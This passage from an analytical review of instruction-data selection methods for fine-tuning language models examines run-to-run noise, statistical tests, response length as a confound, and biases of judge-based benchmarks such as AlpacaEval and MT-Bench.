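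This explanation requires the score to level off quite strongly. If the score rose with the logarithm of the number of good examples, perfect selection would bring the same gain at every budget, because the ratio of 10 to 7 never changes. Neither Shen nor Diddee and Ippolito varied the proportion of bad examples and the budget separately, so this explanation is untested too.

Small pools may also help because a less strict cut-off reduces the harm from extreme scores, as with IFD and perplexity in Ivison and colleagues' experiments.

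Small random subsets also vary more in content by chance. If 2% of a pool is code, a random 1,000 examples will contain 20 examples of code, give or take about 4, while a random 10,000 will contain 200, give or take 14. Relative to the expected count, the variation is about three times larger in the smaller subset. A random draw is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, so this variation does not favour selection on average. But it makes large gaps in both directions more common, and researchers are more likely to publish a method that happened to win.

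Indirect evidence suggests that results vary more with small training sets. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports the accuracy of models tuned with five random seeds on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks. The standard deviation was about 4.3 points on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and about 0.3 on QQP, where it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers suggest that the stable tasks are stable because they have larger datasets or are easier, but the results do not distinguish between these explanations.

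### How much do equally good runs differ?

Even with a fixed training set, two runs rarely give the same model. The random seed sets the order of the examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of the added weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one training recipe with new seeds and changed nothing else. Its benchmark had 1,000 questions, which implies a sampling error of ±3.4 points. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, so an error bar based on the number of test questions would have left out most of the uncertainty.

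*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama on Dolly for four passes with five seeds. The model's score for harmful responses ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

For instruction selection, the best source is the set of random baselines that Xia and colleagues trained. Because each run used a different random subset, the scores include variation from the choice of examples as well as from training. The five averages for 10,000 OpenHermes examples were:

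- *Qwen2 7B:* 57.04, 59.26, 58.29, 57.83 and 58.12, with a mean of 58.1 and a standard deviation of 0.80.
- *Llama 3 8B:* 51.64, 52.77, 53.69, 54.01 and 52.89, with a mean of 53.0 and a standard deviation of 0.92.

A comparison between two single runs is noisier than either run, because both runs vary. The standard deviation of the difference is √2 times that of a single run, or 1.1 points for Qwen2 and 1.3 for Llama 3. If the scores follow a bell curve, single runs of two equally good methods will differ by more than 2 points about 8% of the time with Qwen2 and 13% of the time with Llama 3. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a single run's standard deviation, and the true value for Qwen2 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.3 points.

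Individual benchmarks vary more than the average. These are the standard deviations over the same five runs:

| Benchmark | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| BBH | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| HumanEval | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| IFEval, strict | 1.8 | 2.2 |

A 2-point gain would be hard to explain by chance on MMLU but would be very weak evidence of a real improvement on HumanEval. The Llama 3 scores on GSM8K range from 53.90 to 59.74, so one lucky draw could produce an apparent gain of nearly 6 points.

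At 10,000 examples, most of this variation probably comes from the training itself rather than from which examples were drawn. If the draw were the main source, making the subsets five times larger should have cut the standard deviation by more than half. Xia and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 50,000, and the standard deviation barely changed. It went from 0.80 to 0.74 for Qwen2 on OpenHermes, from 0.49 to 0.50 for Qwen2 on WildChat, and from 0.62 to 0.52 for Llama 3 on WildChat. Differences between subsets may still matter at 1,000 examples. But if training is the larger source of noise at 10,000, drawing several random baselines is not enough, because the selected subset also needs several training runs.

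### Which single-run gains are larger than the noise?

If two methods were equally good, single runs of each would differ by less than 2.2 points for Qwen2 and 2.6 for Llama 3 about 95% of the time, based on the spread Xia and colleagues found on OpenHermes. These figures are only a rough guide for other papers, because those papers use different benchmarks and judge-based scores may be more or less stable than automatic ones.

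MIG's five leads over random selection range from 2.0 to 3.9 points. Three exceed the larger threshold, and one falls between the two thresholds. Chance is a poor explanation for all five together, since they average 3.0 points and all favor MIG.

MIG's advantage over other selection methods is less certain. Chen and colleagues report that on the Tülu 3 pool it beats the next-best method by 2.20 points with Llama, 1.85 with Mistral and 1.31 with Qwen. They report smaller margins of 0.41 points on OpenHermes and 0.99 on X-sota. None of these differences would be distinguishable from the noise in Xia and colleagues' experiments.

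However, MIG's benchmark average may be more stable than theirs. The 14 alternative settings that Chen and colleagues tried all scored within 1.25 points of each other, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.4. If that is right, the three Tülu 3 gaps are larger than chance usually produces. But 0.4 may be too low, because slightly different settings select many of the same examples.

Choosing the best of several runs adds another bias. If 15 settings are equally good, the highest score averages about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. That is 0.7 points if the standard deviation is 0.4, and 1.6 points if it is 0.92, as with Llama 3 on OpenHermes. MIG's best setting scored 1.0 point above the average of the others, so luck could account for the whole difference.

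GIP's results on GSM8K also come from single runs. Its 0.72-point lead with Mistral at 20% of the data is easily within the noise, given how much GSM8K scores varied for Llama 3. The leads of 5 or 6 points at the smallest budget are harder to attribute to noise, especially since GIP with GPT-4o's ratings beat random selection in all 12 comparisons.

If the score from a single run has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Averaging five runs on each side, as in the ADG experiments, reduces this to 0.5 points, which is too small to explain even ADG's smallest lead of 2.3 points.

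### Is the null result any more reliable?

Studies that find no advantage need the same scrutiny, since noise can also hide a real gain. Xia and colleagues tested whether each method differed significantly from the five random runs at a budget of 10,000. None of the 24 p-values was below 0.30, and they concluded that no method was better than random selection, but their test was very unlikely to lead to any other conclusion.

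They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two groups of scores by rank. Every score in one group is paired with every score in the other, and U is the number of pairs in which the first group's score is higher. The p-value is the probability of a U at least that high if the two groups do not really differ.

The paper does not specify which scores went into each group. Recalculating six of the 24 p-values from the published scores reproduces all six if one group contains the method's seven columns (six benchmark scores and their average) and the other contains the same seven columns from all five random runs. The test would then compare 7 scores with 35, mixing GSM8K scores of around 82 with IFEval scores of around 36.

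Ranking scores from different benchmarks together hides almost any realistic gain. Suppose a method beats all five random runs on every benchmark, and that the benchmarks are far enough apart for their scores not to overlap. Its score in the lowest column beats only the 5 random scores in that column. Its score in the next column beats 10, and so on up to 35:

U = 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 25 + 30 + 35 = 140

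If the method were no better than random selection, the expected U would be 122.5, with a standard deviation of 29.6. A perfect record therefore gives a p-value of about 0.28. Without the average column, the test would compare 6 scores with 30. U would then be 105, the expected value 90 and the standard deviation 23.6, giving a p-value of about 0.26.

Some columns in the actual data overlap, which allows slightly lower p-values. With Qwen2 and OpenHermes, a hypothetical method that scored one point above the best random run on every benchmark would average 60.5, about three standard deviations above the random mean, but its p-value would still be 0.20.

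A better test compares each method's average with the mean of the five random runs. The table shows this difference at 10,000 examples.

| Method | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −4.1 | −5.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| IFD | −3.0 | −4.3 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| ZIP | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| SelectIT | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
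| LESS | −2.6 | −2.2 | −5.3 | +0.2 |
| DiverseEvol | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.3 |

Combining the spread of the random runs across the four columns gives a standard deviation of 0.73. This assumes that the noise is about the same in each column, which is only roughly true. The standard error of each difference is then

0.73 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.80

where the 1 stands for the method's single run and the 1/5 for the mean of five random runs. By a one-sided t-test, a lead has to exceed about 1.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. Only DiverseEvol's lead with Qwen2 on OpenHermes does, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 comparisons.

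The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, here 24. This raises the required lead to about 2.7 points, and no method comes close. Xia and colleagues' conclusion that no method is significantly better therefore still holds under a more suitable test.

The corrected test also shows that some methods are significantly worse. Testing for losses as well as gains raises the threshold to about 2.9 points, and five losses still exceed it. Four come from cross-entropy ranking and IFD on OpenHermes, with both models, and the fifth comes from LESS on WildChat with Qwen2. The evidence that the two information scores do harm on OpenHermes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the other methods make no difference.

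This test could easily have missed a real gain of 1 or 2 points. Corrected for 24 comparisons, it would detect a 2-point gain only about one time in five. For a single comparison planned in advance, it would detect a 2-point gain nearly four times in five, but a 1-point gain less than a third of the time. Detecting a 1-point gain four times in five would take seven or eight training runs on selected data and as many on random subsets.

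## Do the information scores beat simple rules?

A score that beats random selection is still not worth computing if a rule that needs no language model does as well. The obvious one is to choose the longest responses. Others give each topic or source its share of the selected data. In most of the tests so far, choosing by length does at least as well as IFD or cross-entropy, but in one large pool it does badly.

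### Choosing the longest responses

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on the LIMA examples in 46.3% of comparisons, and preferred the LIMA model's answers in 28.3%. GPT-4 also preferred the long-response model's answers to those of a model trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highest. Most of the long examples had a rating of only 3.5 out of 5. But on tests of knowledge and reasoning with fixed answers, the models trained on the longest and the highest-rated examples did equally well, each improving on the base model by about 1%.

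Shen tested the same rule against random selection, and GPT-4 judged the rule better on all three pools. Across seven automatically scored benchmarks, the model trained on the longest Alpaca responses averaged 49.90, compared with 47.90 for random selection and 48.11 for the highest-rated examples. Almost half of the 2-point lead over random selection comes from BBH.

Neither study included an information score. Xia and colleagues tested both information scores and the version of the length rule that draws on every k-means cluster. The table compares this version with the mean of their five random subsets of 10,000 and with ZIP, which did better than cross-entropy and IFD in all four columns.

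| | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of five | 58.11 | 53.00 | 59.16 | 53.35 |
| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |
| Length within clusters | 58.20 | 56.23 | 58.58 | 55.51 |
| Length minus random | +0.1 | +3.2 | −0.6 | +2.2 |

With Llama 3, the length rule clearly beats random selection. Its 3.2-point lead on OpenHermes is about four standard errors and exceeds the corrected threshold of 2.7 points, which none of the six more elaborate methods reached. Xia and colleagues do not state how many examples the length rule selected, but with Llama 3 it also beats every random subset of 50,000 examples. About two thirds of the OpenHermes lead comes from IFEval, which counts twice in the average. The WildChat lead is spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

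The rule does not help Qwen2, and on WildChat both ZIP and cross-entropy ranking beat it by almost 2 points. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models gain most from long texts. These results fit that explanation, since Llama 3 averages 43.24 before tuning and Qwen2 averages 52.90, but two models are too few to establish it.

Fu and colleagues compared length with IFD, without clusters, by training models on 5% of Alpaca-GPT4. The two methods practically tied. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.82 when trained on the longest responses and 46.94 when trained on those chosen by IFD. Qwen2.5 7B scored 56.88 and 56.81. With T-SHIRT, the researchers' refinement of IFD, Llama scored 47.71 and Qwen 57.52.

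T-SHIRT beats random selection by 4.7 points with Llama and 7.8 with Qwen, but choosing the longest responses beats random selection by 3.8 and 7.2. Much of both gains comes from GSM8K, where the random runs seem to have suffered from a formatting failure. On the other seven benchmarks, the length rule's gain is still about 70% of T-SHIRT's with both models. On Magpie, the larger and better filtered pool, the length rule scored 68.26 on the automatically scored benchmarks, slightly below IFD (68.96), and T-SHIRT scored 69.21.

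Choosing the longest responses did worse than random selection in the pool of 2 million examples that Shu and colleagues used. With 70,000 examples, the longest responses scored 74.24, compared with 82.58 for random selection. With 100,000, they scored 74.53, compared with 82.55. These are averages of five runs, so noise cannot explain an 8-point loss. Most of the loss comes from BBH, where the longest responses scored 57.74 with 70,000 examples, compared with 78.39 for random selection.

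One possible cause is that training truncated every example at 2,048 tokens, so the longest responses would often have lost their final answers. Another, as with cross-entropy, is the strict selection cut-off. The longest 3.5% of a pool that mixes reasoning, conversation and specialised business tasks may consist largely of one kind of example. Even in Alpaca, Shen found that about 70% of the instructions with the longest responses ask the model to write, generate, create or compose something. Xia and colleagues' version of the length rule is probably safer, because its clusters would limit this imbalance.

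Diddee and Ippolito found no consistent benefit from choosing the longest responses from smaller pools either. An information score ought to beat selection by length, which is risky to use on an unfamiliar pool.

### Length inside the scores

Length may do so well against IFD partly because IFD already favours long responses, as does cross-entropy when Xia and colleagues sum it over all tokens. Longer responses also give the model more text to learn from, because budgets limit the number of examples, not tokens. At the average lengths in Yin and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B, 10,000 examples selected by IFD contain as much text as 16,000 random ones, while 10,000 selected by ZIP contain only as much as 5,600 random ones. A comparison at an equal number of tokens would be more favourable to ZIP and less favourable to IFD.

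Averaging over tokens does not always remove the effect of length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied scores that select the responses most predictable to a model, the reverse of cross-entropy ranking. These scores are often used to choose among worked solutions by stronger models. The researchers collected 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems, five from each of four models, and kept the five with the highest average log-probability. They also tried the lowest perplexity, the lowest entropy, and a version that scores each reasoning step with only a few earlier steps as context. All four criteria favoured solutions with long steps.

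The cause is the first token of each step, which is hard to predict because the reasoning could go in many directions at that point. Suppose the first token costs 6 nats and every later token half a nat. A 10-token step then averages

(6 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 1.05 nats per token

and a 60-token step averages

(6 + 59 × 0.5) / 60 = 0.59 nats per token

The longer step looks more natural to the model even though its tokens are just as predictable, position by position.

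Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. One leaves the first tokens out of the average, and the other uses a linear regression to estimate how much the share of first tokens changes the score, then subtracts that amount. They tuned four Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and reported average gains of 6.3 and 9.1 points over the step-by-step score, the better of the two uncorrected methods they trained with.

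Their results also show how little of that gain depends on choosing predictable solutions. They tried selecting the solutions with the *lowest* regression-corrected scores, the opposite of what the method recommends. Averaged over the four models and four mathematics benchmarks, the accuracies were:

| Selection from the 800 problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step score, uncorrected | 43.1 |
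| Corrected score, highest | 54.1 |
| Corrected score, lowest | 50.6 |

Choosing from the wrong end of the corrected ranking still beats the uncorrected score by 7.5 points, about two thirds of the full gain. Selecting by the uncorrected score apparently made results much worse, and most of the improvement came from no longer using it. The main comparison has no random baseline, which might well have scored between the two corrected selections.

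The cleanest way to control for length is to compare the selected examples with a random subset of matching lengths. *MADS* (2026), which selects examples by the neurons they activate in a model, does this for Alpaca-GPT4, matching only the length of the instructions. The random subset brought an average improvement of 2.28%, compared with 5.10% for the method's selection, so instruction length cannot account for the whole gain. The comparison does not control for response length, which matters more for IFD and cross-entropy.

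*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) ran a similar control on preference data. It trained reward models on 10% of a dataset of response pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher. Training on the longest pairs gave a score of 0.730, and training on random pairs gave 0.719. Selecting pairs with the paper's own measure, which is based on how strongly a DPO-tuned model favours one response over the other, did substantially better than either. Length seems to explain only a small part of its gain over random selection.

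### Adding clusters to a score

Xia and colleagues also combined clusters with four of the methods that rank examples one at a time. Instead of taking the highest scores in the whole OpenHermes pool, they took the highest scores within each cluster:

| Method | Qwen2, alone | Qwen2, in clusters | Llama 3, alone | Llama 3, in clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.02 | 57.24 | 47.59 | 52.52 |
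| IFD | 55.13 | 54.60 | 48.69 | 51.07 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 56.39 | 50.79 | 51.26 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 58.02 | 51.79 | 51.57 |
| Length | – | 58.20 | – | 56.23 |
| Random, mean of five | 58.11 | – | 53.00 | – |

Cross-entropy gains the most, with 3.2 points for Qwen2 and 4.9 for Llama 3. The Qwen2 gain comes entirely from GSM8K, which recovers from 55.04 to 81.12, while every other benchmark falls slightly. With Llama 3, every benchmark improves except MMLU. The other three methods change less, and in two cases they get worse.

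All eight clustered selections fall below the random average. Clustered and random selections cover the topics about equally well, so a score that found the better examples within each topic should beat random selection once clustering is added. Some of the remaining gaps, including both for cross-entropy, are small enough to be noise. Still, the results show no sign that any of the four scores helps once clustering has restored topic coverage.

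The experiment supports the conclusion that ranking examples one at a time can severely reduce the coverage of a varied pool, and that selecting within clusters restores much of it. Xia and colleagues also conclude that diversity matters more than quality. But within clusters, choosing by length beats choosing by cross-entropy by 1.0 point with Qwen2 and 3.7 with Llama 3, so it does matter which examples come from each cluster, at least for Llama 3.

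Selecting for topic coverage alone improves little on random selection, because a random draw already includes each topic roughly in proportion to its size. Shen drew equally from 100 clusters and got about the same overall results as random selection.

An advantage of scoring the subset as a whole is that it can avoid repetition without a separate clustering step. ZIP does this, and on OpenHermes it matches random selection, while cross-entropy and IFD fall well below. But how well such a score works depends on how it measures variety. On the Tülu 3 mix, ZIP, which avoids only repeated strings, did worse than random selection with Llama 3.1 8B, while MIG, which spreads its choices over topics, did better.

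### Equal shares from each source

The sources in the Tülu 2 pool differ greatly in size. When Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples from it, just taking equal numbers from each source raised the average score to 47.5, compared with 44.5 for random selection. Scores rose by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval, by more than 6 on both SQuAD and the programming test, and by 3.8 on GSM8K, but fell by 4.6 on TydiQA.

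The benefit of balancing depends on the number of examples selected and the pool they come from. With 10,000 examples from the same pool, balancing raises the average by only 0.4 points, and all of that comes from AlpacaEval. On the six automatically scored benchmarks, the balanced subset does 1.8 points worse than the plain one. With 326,000 examples, it does 2.0 points better on those six. In the unfiltered Tülu 3 pool, balancing makes almost no difference.

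In an uneven pool, a method compared only with plain random sampling may therefore get credit for rebalancing the sources. The embedding methods that Ivison and colleagues tested with 326,000 examples show how much the choice of baseline can matter:

| Method | Score | Lead over plain random | Lead over balanced random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 50.9 | +6.4 | +3.4 |
| Similarity, GTR | 48.0 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
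| Similarity, NV-Embed | 45.3 | +0.8 | −2.2 |

All three methods look useful compared with plain random sampling, but only RDS+ clearly beats the balanced baseline. IFD and the perplexity rules do worse than both baselines.

The same question applies to the corrected scores for reasoning data. Wang and colleagues report that the uncorrected methods took too many solutions from one of the four source models, and that the corrected ones sampled the models more evenly. A random subset with equal numbers from each model would have shown how much of the improvement came from even sampling alone.

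MIG's published gains are also measured against plain random draws, and it is designed to spread its selection across topics. Rebalancing could explain some of its lead, particularly on OpenHermes, which combines 16 sources. Rebalancing is less likely to explain much of the lead on the Tülu 3 mix, because experts had already chosen that mix's proportions.

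## How much of the advantage comes from judge-based benchmarks?

Models trained on long responses tend to write long answers, which many of the language models used as judges prefer. A method that selects long or ChatGPT-like examples can therefore raise a model's win rate without making it more capable. When Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool, AlpacaEval was the only benchmark on which IFD beat both random baselines. MIG's lead over random selection depends much less on judges.

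### How AlpacaEval and MT-Bench work

In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the tested model's response to each prompt with one from a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It receives the two responses in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

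AlpacaEval scores depend heavily on which model the responses are compared with. AlpacaEval 1 uses OpenAI's old Davinci-003, and AlpacaEval 2 uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3.1 8B tuned on the official Tülu 3 mix scores 71.9 in tests by Ivison and colleagues, who used the first version, and 8.94 in tests by Chen and colleagues, who used the second version and a different judge. A 3-point gain in one paper is therefore not comparable with a 3-point gain in the other.

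MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups. There is no baseline model, and the judge grades each response from 1 to 10.

Neither benchmark needs a reference answer, so both can cover open-ended requests that MMLU and GSM8K cannot. Their verdicts also reflect human preferences to some extent. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agrees with human judgments more than 80% of the time. Across 38 models, AlpacaEval's ranking correlates at 0.94 with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. But those 38 models range from small open models to the best commercial ones of early 2024. Two models tuned on different subsets of the same pool are much more alike, so a benchmark may rank them wrongly even if it ranks very different models correctly.

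### What do judges reward?

Dubois and colleagues measured the effect of length by asking the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail.

Newer judges differ more in how much they favour longer responses. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models judge 50 pairs of responses, each made up of a response and a padded version nearly three times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With so few pairs, the last two scores could be due to chance. Judges that process images as well as text also favour longer responses with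 the same meaning, according to *MM-JudgeBias* (2026).

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. When two responses had the same content but only one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted one, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The order of the responses, which strongly affected judges in 2023, made almost no difference.

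Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, looked at how judges weigh style against accuracy. They asked four judges for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on five criteria. The overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. Each judge gave all six verdicts in one reply, so a good overall impression may have raised the style score instead of the other way round. Their second experiment avoids this problem by altering the responses:

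| Change to every response | Fall in judge's score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Comparing the 13% with the 96% is not quite fair, because one wrong fact affects only a small part of a response, while sarcasm affects all of it. Still, a judge that penalises brevity about five times as heavily as a major error measures accuracy poorly.

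The evidence that judges favour their own outputs is weaker. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) could not establish whether they do. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which reanalyses MT-Bench judgments, finds that GPT-4 agrees closely with experts but seems to favour responses from its own model. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models. Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 45.5% when it judged itself and 32.7% and 28.2% under the other two judges, but all three judges ranked the five models in the same order. Such a bias could affect data selection results indirectly, because much instruction data comes from ChatGPT or GPT-4, and a judge that favours its own style may also favour models trained to imitate it.

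### What length control corrects

Dubois and colleagues correct for length with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh(ΔL/σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) γₓ]

The first term is the difference in general quality between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second term, ΔL is the difference in length between their responses, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects the verdicts on this model. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length has less effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of prompt x. To get the *length-controlled win rate*, the researchers fit the regression, set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts.

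Suppose two models are equally good, but the tested model's longer answers make the length term 0.8. The predicted win rate is then logistic(0.8), or 69%. Removing the term lowers it to 50%.

The length correction works well for GPT-4 Turbo, whose corrected win rate ranges from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when verbose. It also raises the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. For weaker models, it removes less of the effect. Claude 2.1 still goes from 18.2% to 30.3%, compared with 9.2% to 24.4% before the correction. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one version of Llama 3 8B has length-controlled win rates from 23% to 29% depending only on the length requested, a range larger than many of the gains that selection papers report.

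One reason for the remaining effect may be that the regression estimates φ separately for each model, using prompts on which that model's answers are unusually long or short relative to the baseline's. If its answers are longer by a similar amount on every prompt, the regression can hardly distinguish length from quality. The regression also includes a penalty on φ, which shifts an ambiguous effect to the quality term. A model tuned on uniformly long responses could therefore keep part of its unearned advantage from length.

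Length control does not correct for formatting, tone or the judge's bias toward its own outputs, although Dubois and colleagues note that similar terms could be added for other biases. The length-controlled score can also be manipulated. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) achieved an 86.5% length-controlled win rate with a program that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt.

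### IFD wins on AlpacaEval and loses almost everywhere else

Ivison and colleagues used AlpacaEval 1 at its default settings, without length control. With 326,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool, their results for Llama 2 7B were:

| Benchmark | Scored by | Random | Balanced random | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Judge | 33.9 | 43.2 | 57.4 |
| SQuAD | Word overlap | 81.5 | 87.9 | 17.0 |
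| TydiQA | Word overlap | 55.3 | 50.7 | 39.5 |
| MMLU | Fixed answers | 52.2 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| BBH | Fixed answers | 44.5 | 45.1 | 41.2 |
| GSM8K | Fixed answers | 18.0 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| HumanEval | Running the code | 25.7 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Average | | 44.5 | 47.5 | 35.7 |

Of the 11 training sets compared at this size, the one chosen by IFD ranks second on AlpacaEval and last on the seven-benchmark average. Testing only on AlpacaEval would have shown IFD leading plain random selection by 23.5 points and balanced random selection by 14.2.

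Ivison and colleagues attribute IFD's AlpacaEval score to its preference for ChatGPT-style data, which here means ShareGPT. In support of this explanation, AlpacaEval scores rise with ShareGPT's share of the training set. A plain random draw, which like the pool is about 1.7% ShareGPT, scores 33.9, a balanced draw of 326,000 examples, which would be about 14% ShareGPT, scores 43.2, and the official Tülu 2 mix, which is 34% ShareGPT, scores 54.4. Other sources change at the same time, so ShareGPT may not account for the whole difference.

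An earlier study, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), shows the same effect with one dataset at a time. The researchers tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of 12 instruction datasets. The model tuned on ShareGPT had a 70.5% win rate on AlpacaEval and scored 30.5 on TydiQA. The one tuned on FLAN, whose responses are less than a tenth as long on average, had a 3.2% win rate and scored 47.2 on TydiQA. Across the 12 datasets, the average length of the training responses has a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the AlpacaEval score and −0.6 with the TydiQA score.

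But the proportion of ShareGPT data cannot explain IFD's large drop on SQuAD. The official Tülu 2 mix has at least as high a proportion, and the model trained on it still scores 86.9. That mix also contains about 49,000 FLAN examples, many of which teach short answers. IFD tends to select long responses to short instructions, so it probably keeps very few of these. A training set can therefore do well on both AlpacaEval and SQuAD, and IFD's drop looks like another result of poor coverage.

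The SQuAD result probably exaggerates what the model has lost, because the benchmark also rewards a particular style. Its score, F1, combines *precision*, the share of the response's words that match the reference answer, with *recall*, the share of the reference that the response contains. Suppose the reference has two words and the model gives a correct 20-word sentence that includes both. Precision is 0.1 and recall is 1, so

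F1 = 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.18

A model that answered every question correctly in sentences like this would score about 18, close to IFD's 17.0. In pilot experiments, Ivison and colleagues found that models often gave correct answers that were too wordy. They added three examples to the prompt to prevent this, but the IFD model may still have given wordy answers.

The four benchmarks that use neither a judge nor word overlap give a fairer picture of IFD. It averages 34.1 on them, compared with 35.1 for plain random selection and 37.7 for balanced. IFD is still no better than random selection, but the gap is far smaller than the SQuAD score suggests. Much of the contrast in the table comes from one test that rewards long answers and another that penalises them.

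### How far do benchmarks disagree?

Diddee and Ippolito corrected their AlpacaEval win rates for length, but the results still didn't match those from other benchmarks. With 1,000 training examples, win rates and IFEval accuracy were at best weakly correlated across the selected subsets. At the largest budget, the correlation was close to negative. Both benchmarks are meant to measure how well a model follows instructions, but IFEval checks only explicit requirements, while AlpacaEval relies on a judge's general preference.

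Some of this disagreement may arise because the win rates measure a lead over random selection from the same pool, while IFEval accuracy is an absolute score that also depends on the pool. The evaluation used only 300 AlpacaEval prompts, and the resulting noise lowers the correlation further. The result shows that win rates predict IFEval accuracy poorly in experiments of this size, but not that the two abilities conflict.

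Automatically scored benchmarks can also disagree with each other. Random selection was the worst method on every pool when measured by MMLU, but it was competitive when scores were averaged over seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, especially at larger budgets. Reporting only MMLU would have made every selection method look useful.

MMLU may not be able to distinguish between these methods. In the main training setup, models trained on 1,000 examples chosen by IFD, AlpaGasus or response length all scored between 34.3% and 35.4%. Changing the learning rate and its schedule moved a score by as much as 0.8 points, so the ranking could easily depend on the training settings.

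Diddee and Ippolito also tested on LLMBar, in which the trained model picks the response that follows an instruction more faithfully. Although a difference of a few points in any single comparison could be chance with only 100 test items, the full dataset did better than both random and selected subsets every time.

Larger differences in training data can also move scores on judge-based benchmarks and fixed-answer tests in opposite directions. Feuer and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B models tuned on 450,000 Magpie examples and on 330,000 examples from the Tülu 2 mix. On Arena-Hard, a judge-based benchmark, the Magpie model scored 18.0 and the Tülu model 4.3. But the Magpie model scored lower on fixed-answer tests of knowledge (23.6 against 25.5), instruction following (36.6 against 43.8) and safety (43.9 against 50.6). Preference tuning can also raise scores on judge-based benchmarks while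 knowledge declines.

### MIG's gains by kind of benchmark

Chen and colleagues report three judge-based benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and WildBench, which uses difficult requests from real users. The judge for all three is an open model, CompassJudger-1-32B. Comparing them with the six automatically scored benchmarks shows how much of MIG's gain depends on the judge:

| Pool and model | Judged, vs random | Automatic, vs random | Judged, vs full pool | Automatic, vs full pool |
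|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, Llama 3.1 8B | +3.63 | +3.39 | +4.59 | −1.15 |
| Tülu 3, Mistral 7B | +4.84 | +1.60 | – | – |
| Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 7B | +2.21 | +2.78 | +4.16 | −0.18 |
| OpenHermes 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B | +5.13 | +2.61 | +1.21 | −3.19 |
| X-sota, Llama 3.1 8B | +3.04 | +0.94 | +1.47 | −2.25 |

The automatic figures for Qwen use averages recalculated from the individual benchmark scores, because two of the printed averages do not match them.

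MIG's overall advantage over the full pool comes entirely from the judged benchmarks. In all four comparisons, MIG scores higher than the full pool on these benchmarks and lower on the automatic ones, although with Qwen the loss is negligible. The weighting of the overall average also helps MIG. If all nine benchmarks counted equally, its lead over the full Tülu 3 mix with Llama would fall from 1.7 points to 0.8.

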